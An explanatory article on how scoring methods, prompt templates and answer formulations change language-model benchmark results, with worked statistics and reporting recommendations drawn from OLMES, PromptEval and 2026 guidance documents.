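*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent judging prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts for several of them. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and other settings. All were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate on the study's main test, but a longer, more detailed prompt lowered its measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%. On ambiguous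 items, two designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Changing the judge may therefore have little effect on a model's measured accuracy if the model states its answers plainly, but a large effect if it often hedges.

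## Comparing models fairly

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, found three programs in use for the same test. All three put five solved examples in the prompt, so these are not zero-shot results. The prompts were nearly identical, but the programs scored different things:

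- The original program, from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- Stanford's HELM had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the right letter.
- EleutherAI's testing library, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Letter, by probability | Letter, generated | Letter and answer text |
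|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon 40B with the original program and 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. The two programs that scored only the answer letter agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, so taking the letter from probabilities or from generated text made little difference. Including the answer text changed the scores by up to 15 points.

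The prompts differed slightly, since EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Biderman and colleagues later ran a cleaner test without solved examples, keeping the original MMLU prompt but scoring the answer texts instead of the letters. Mistral 7B fell from 58.6% to 48.3%, while Falcon 7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%. Strong models again lost accuracy and weak ones gained some, so the choice of string to score probably caused the 2023 reversal.

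The probability of a complete answer is P(letter) × P(text | letter), which brings back the length bias that lettered options are supposed to remove. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.5 and "B" 0.3, and then copies each token of the chosen option from the prompt with a probability of 0.955. If option A has 20 tokens and option B has five, the complete answers have probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.24, so B is chosen. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, because its letter choices are already at chance level and the text may carry some information.

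EleutherAI's library then adopted the original method, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. Before the library changed, a developer who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly could have tested the model with it, found a score 15 points below the published one, and concluded that the training had failed.

### Scores from different papers

Gu and colleagues collected published scores for ARC-Challenge. The last column gives their own results with OLMES. A dagger marks scores that use the multiple-choice formulation. The other scores use the cloze formulation, as far as the sources document it.

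| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral 7B paper | Falcon paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | 44.5 | – | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 53.7† | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 67.6† | 67.3† |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | 54.9 | – | 78.6† |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | – | 78.6† | 79.3† |
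| Solved examples | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Llama 3 8B is 0.8 points ahead of Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard and 11 points ahead on the Llama 3 model card, though both sources could call their test "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Gu and colleagues ran the two models in both formulations with the same five examples. Llama 3 8B scored 57.1% and Llama 2 13B scored 56.2% by cloze, compared with 79.3% and 67.3% by letter. The formulation alone is therefore enough to produce both the small gap and the large one.

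Using the scores each developer reports for its own model can be even worse. Mistral 7B scores 55.5% in its paper and Llama 3 8B scores 78.6% on its model card, a gap of 23 points, compared with 0.7 points when both are evaluated with OLMES.

A benchmark score's confidence interval describes how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions, and leaves out the variation between readouts. In Biderman and colleagues' zero-shot tests, Mixtral 8x7B scored 56.7% ± 2.8 on ARC-Challenge by cloze and 81.3% ± 2.2 by letter. The report that introduced Mixtral does not describe its evaluation setup, and Biderman and colleagues got scores consistent with its published figure only by using lettered options.

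### Three meanings of "fair"

Let A(m, r) be the accuracy of model m with readout r, where r includes the template. A comparison can use any of three quantities:

| Approach | Quantity | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout | A(m, r₀) | accuracy under one stated procedure |
| Best readout | max over r of A(m, r) | what the model can do after tuning |
| Average readout | mean over r of A(m, r) | what a user gets from an arbitrary reasonable prompt |

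*STEM* (2025), a method for ranking models with fewer test items, takes the first approach, using the same templates for all models to reduce variability and make answers easier to extract. A fixed readout takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it favours models trained on similar prompts. Biderman and colleagues point out that the problem has no neutral solution for instruction-tuned models. Using each model's intended format can change the difficulty of the task, and ignoring it penalises models trained on other formats. They still recommend using the same prompts for every model unless there is a good reason not to.

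The argument for using each model's best readout is that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, allows prompts and settings to differ between models in tests of what models can do, but requires the same scoring criteria and graders for all. Separating prompts and settings from scoring works well for written replies but is harder with probabilities, because listing the options in the prompt changes both the question and the strings that the readout can score.

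Comparing models by their best readouts favours models whose accuracy varies a lot between prompts and models tested with more prompts. The comparison can be very misleading if testers work on improving the readout for only one model. In tests of contextual calibration, for example, a calibrated GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters classified news topics more accurately than an uncalibrated one with 175 billion.

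Averaging accuracy across prompt templates favours models that handle many wordings. The result depends on which templates are included, so a set full of odd prompts would penalise a model for failing on inputs that nobody would use.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that the choice between reporting maximum and average accuracy over prompt templates should depend on the purpose. Someone building an application with a fixed prompt needs the maximum, while the developer of a general model should report the average. On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first among 16 models when each model was scored on its best template, both with 74%. Their averages over all templates were 17% and 15%.

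For products that need both, they propose a combined score:

CPS = Max × [1 − (Max − Average)].

Falcon-Instruct gets 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. A model that scored 40% with every template would get 0.40 and rank higher, although its best result is far lower.

### Choosing a readout on the test items

The highest of several measured accuracies is usually too high, because choosing the highest favors results that chance has raised. Suppose 20 templates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an experimenter tests each on a separate sample of 500 items. The results vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 points. The highest of 20 such results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the top template scores 73.8% on average. With 100 items per template, it scores 78.6%. In practice, experimenters test all the templates on the same items, and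 the model tends to get the same ones right with each template, which makes the inflation smaller.

The remedy is to choose on one set of items and report the accuracy on another. Mizrahi and colleagues advise this for their maximum score. The International Network calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing, and suggests three separate sets:

1. Two to five items for trying things out by hand.
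2. About 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings.
3. The remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

With 500 labelled items, this split leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points, compared with 2 if all 500 were scored. A comparison that selects each model's best readout on separate items can therefore miss differences that a fixed readout would detect. The percentages are only a starting point, and with a large dataset a much smaller share can go to tuning.

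### How OLMES settles the choices

OLMES fixes nearly every evaluation choice in advance. Each question follows "Question:" and each answer follows "Answer:", except in a few tasks that this wording doesn't suit. Lettered options have a space before the letter, so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the answer. Only the MMLU prompt includes an instruction. Every prompt contains five examples, because Gu and colleagues found that examples convey the task more reliably than a zero-shot prompt. They chose the examples by hand to cover the possible answers evenly. The correction for answer length or prior probability depends on the task but not on the model.

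The standard also specifies details that papers often omit. It uses the test set if the correct answers are public and the validation set otherwise. For most datasets with more than 1,500 items, it draws a fixed random sample of 1,000, on the grounds that the prompt format affects the score more than additional items would. For MMLU, it averages the accuracies of the 57 subjects, so a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many.

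Only the formulation can differ between models, because OLMES keeps the higher of each model's cloze and letter scores. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the 15 models in the main comparison scored close to chance in the letter format.

The objection to reporting each model's higher score is that two models may be compared using different formulations. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B gets its 54.2% from the cloze formulation and Llama 2 13B gets its 67.3% from answering with letters. The official gap is 13.1 points, but it is 2.0 points if both models are scored by cloze and 14.7 if both are scored by letter. A model's score could also jump during training because the model has learned to answer with letters, with no comparable gain in knowledge.

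Keeping the higher of two scores also inflates the reported accuracy slightly. If the two formulations have the same true accuracy and independent errors, the higher score on 1,000 items is too high by up to about 0.9 points on average. This matters little when one formulation is far ahead, as is often the case. The first objection is more serious, but publishing both scores largely answers it. Gu and colleagues publish both, so the gaps above can be computed.

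The OLMES paper also tests whether small changes to the prompt affect scores. For five models and three tasks, it changes the punctuation and replaces "Answer" with "Correct answer", swaps three of the five examples, or does both. The average score over these three variants and the standard prompt was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score, so the paper concludes that averaging is not worth four times the computation. This result supports the OLMES standard for prompts close to its own, but it is weaker evidence for zero-shot prompts, which have no examples to show the model what an answer looks like.

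### Averaging over many templates

Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the incorrect versions by hand. This left about 240 wordings per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder problems. They tested each wording on up to 100 items and measured how well the wordings agreed on the ranking of the models. For m wordings and n models, the measure is Kendall's W:

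W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n)),

where R_i is the sum of model i's ranks over all the wordings and R̄ is the mean of these sums. If all wordings give the same ranking, W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, it is close to 0.

Agreement between the model rankings from different wordings (W) was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings led to mostly opposite rankings. The BIG-bench Hard prompts included an example of the answer format, so the lower agreement on LMENTRY may be partly due to replies that the scoring program could not read. Hua and colleagues found that rankings became more stable on several tests when a judge marked the replies.

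The benchmark's own wording also tended to raise scores. In a smaller test on four OpenAI models, it scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. For the base model davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points.

Running 175 templates on 100 items takes 17,500 runs per model. To estimate the average over all templates with fewer runs, Mizrahi and colleagues drew one template at random for each item. Each template is equally likely to be paired with each item, so the expected result equals that average. One pass takes 100 runs, as many as testing a single template. They made 20 passes, for a total of 2,000 runs.

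This method gives the average but not the best, worst or median template. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution with a method called PromptEval. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered different questions. Let Y_ij be 1 if the language model answers item j correctly with template i, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version,

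P(Y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i describes how well template i works and β_j how hard item j is. The method has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of templates and items to run. Always take a template with the fewest runs so far, and give it an item with the fewest runs among those it has not yet had.
2. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed results most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.
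3. Estimate each template's accuracy from the observed results, and use the predicted probabilities for the items it has not been run on:

   Ŝ_i = (1/J) × [ Σ_observed Y_ij + Σ_unobserved P̂(Y_ij = 1) ],

   where J is the number of items.
4. Sort the estimates and read off the median or any other quantile.

Step 2 is needed because each template gets so few runs. With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template is tested on two items, so its raw accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Raw accuracy would therefore vary enormously between templates even if they were all equally good. The fitted model takes into account whether a template failed on easy or hard items. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding of its text, so that each template's estimate draws on the results of similar templates.

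Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval with 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs per task. Its estimates of central values such as the median were accurate with 200 runs. Estimates of the extremes needed more, which is a drawback for anyone interested in the worst case. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so a full test with 100 templates takes about 25,000 runs. PromptEval estimated quantiles accurately with only as many runs as two to four single-template tests.

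The simple version assumes that a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every item. In practice, switching templates often improves results on some items and worsens them on others. The formula cannot represent this, although the resulting errors may partly cancel in the averages. The method also takes the list of templates as given, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

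They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Within a single subject, most models had an average gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates. When accuracy was averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps were much smaller, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. A single template can therefore be enough to identify a clear leader on a broad benchmark, but it is a poor basis for comparing models with similar accuracy or for claims about one subject.

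Researchers can test judge models in the same way. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade replies from four models of similar ability, using 100 different grading prompts. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the prompts.

### Reporting the difference between two models

A fair comparison of two models uses the same J items and the same I templates for both. For item j under template i, let D_ij be 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of D_ij over all items and templates is model A's average accuracy minus model B's. Pairing the results this way removes the effect of items that are hard for both models.

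The difference varies for three reasons. Some templates suit one model better (standard deviation σ_t), some items do (σ_q), and the rest is specific to a combination of template and item (σ_e). If the templates and items are random samples, the standard error of the mean difference is

SE = √( σ_t² / I + σ_q² / J + σ_e² / (I × J) ).

In an invented example, model A leads by 6 points, σ_t is 4 points, and σ_q and σ_e are 40 points each.

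| Test | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 templates, 500 items | 2.3 | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| 1 template, 500 items | 4.7 | −3.3 to 15.3 |
| 1 template, 500 items, σ_t ignored | 2.5 | 1.0 to 11.0 |

The last row shows what a normal single-template report would give, because one template is not enough to estimate σ_t. Its interval excludes zero, which makes the lead look more secure than it is. Adding more items would not help much, since the first term alone keeps the standard error above 4 points, but adding nine more templates cuts the standard error in half.

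Resampling can estimate the interval without the formula. A program draws I templates and J items with replacement, keeps the two models' results paired, and recomputes the difference. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed differences. The interval will be rough with only a few templates, so it helps to report how many templates each model scored higher on.

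σ_t belongs in the calculation only if the claim extends beyond the ten templates in the test. Otherwise, the differences between those templates are not a source of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

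NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which extend the kind of regression that PromptEval uses by treating question difficulty as a random quantity. These methods separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In tests of 22 leading models, average accuracy was about 83% on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. More questions would therefore help most on the tables task, and repeated runs would help relatively more on the logical fallacies task.

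Repeated runs matter whenever the model samples its answers. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats a benchmark score as an estimate and shows that the estimate has a large variance when the model generates only one answer per item. If each model is run only once, some of the difference between two models' scores may disappear when someone repeats the test.

### What reports disclose in 2026

Some recent papers report results for more than one template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives the worst, average and best score over a set of templates. In one comparison, the method PROMPT-TIES has the higher average (0.531 against 0.528) and best score (0.624 against 0.595), but PROMPT-DARE has the higher worst score (0.457 against 0.439). The better method therefore depends on how willing the user is to accept a low score from a bad prompt, which a single figure would not show. *Understanding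 Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that can fill in several tokens at once, recommends using several templates to compare ways of generating text, and checks its conclusions by leaving out one template at a time.

Most published scores omit information needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, maximum reply length or prompt template. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. The audit used a shared database, so some of the missing settings may appear in documents outside it.

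Scores can rarely be checked against each other, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The audit does not show how much of this disagreement comes from readouts rather than other causes, such as different versions of a model.

Official guidance has begun to address the problem, but it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on automated benchmarks for public comment. Under the International Network's guidance, which builds on that draft, testers should keep the full inputs and outputs, including those of any judge, and record the prompt templates, scoring settings, model version, provider and code version. They should also compare automatic marks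 with human ones on a representative sample, and read replies to find formatting errors and refusals. The guidance does not settle whether a reply that fits no label counts as wrong.

Testing software automates some of this. EleutherAI's library gives each task a version number that changes whenever an update affects the scoring, and it can save the result for every item. The 2024 OLMES paper by Gu and colleagues fully specifies its multiple-choice tests but lists answer extraction from generated text as future work.

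### What a reproducible score requires

Printing the prompt in a paper is not enough. Biderman and colleagues found that printed prompts are often incorrect or hard to match to the code, because their authors have tidied them up for readers. The exact code is the best record. The following details let someone else repeat a zero-shot test or recognise that two scores are not comparable:

| Part of the test | What to report |
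|---|---|
| Model | exact version, base or instruction-tuned, provider, numerical precision |
| Items | dataset version, which part of it, number of items, how they were sampled |
| Prompt | the full text as the model receives it, with spaces, line breaks, chat formatting and any prefilled words |
| Candidates | every label word or answer string, and whether its first token includes a space |
| Score | raw, length-normalised or divided by a prior; the unit of length or the prompt used for the prior |
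| Label calibration | the method, and the dummy inputs or test items behind it |
| Generation | temperature, maximum length, reasoning effort, runs per item |
| Extraction | the parsing code, or the judge's version and full prompt |
| Invalid replies | how many there were, the limit on retries, and whether the rest count as wrong, guessed or excluded |
| Selection | every template and readout tried, and the items used to choose between them |
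| Result | how the tasks were averaged, the chance level, and an interval that states what varied |

Saved outputs are useful even when the evaluation is otherwise fully documented. If the written replies are saved, other researchers can apply a different parser or a different rule for invalid replies without paying for new runs. They can do this even after a company has withdrawn the model. To compare probability readouts, they need the log-probability and length of every candidate, and its prior if the score uses one.

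Even then, a second run may not match the first exactly. Gu and colleagues note that the type of processor and the number of items it handles at once can slightly change the computed probabilities, which is enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied.
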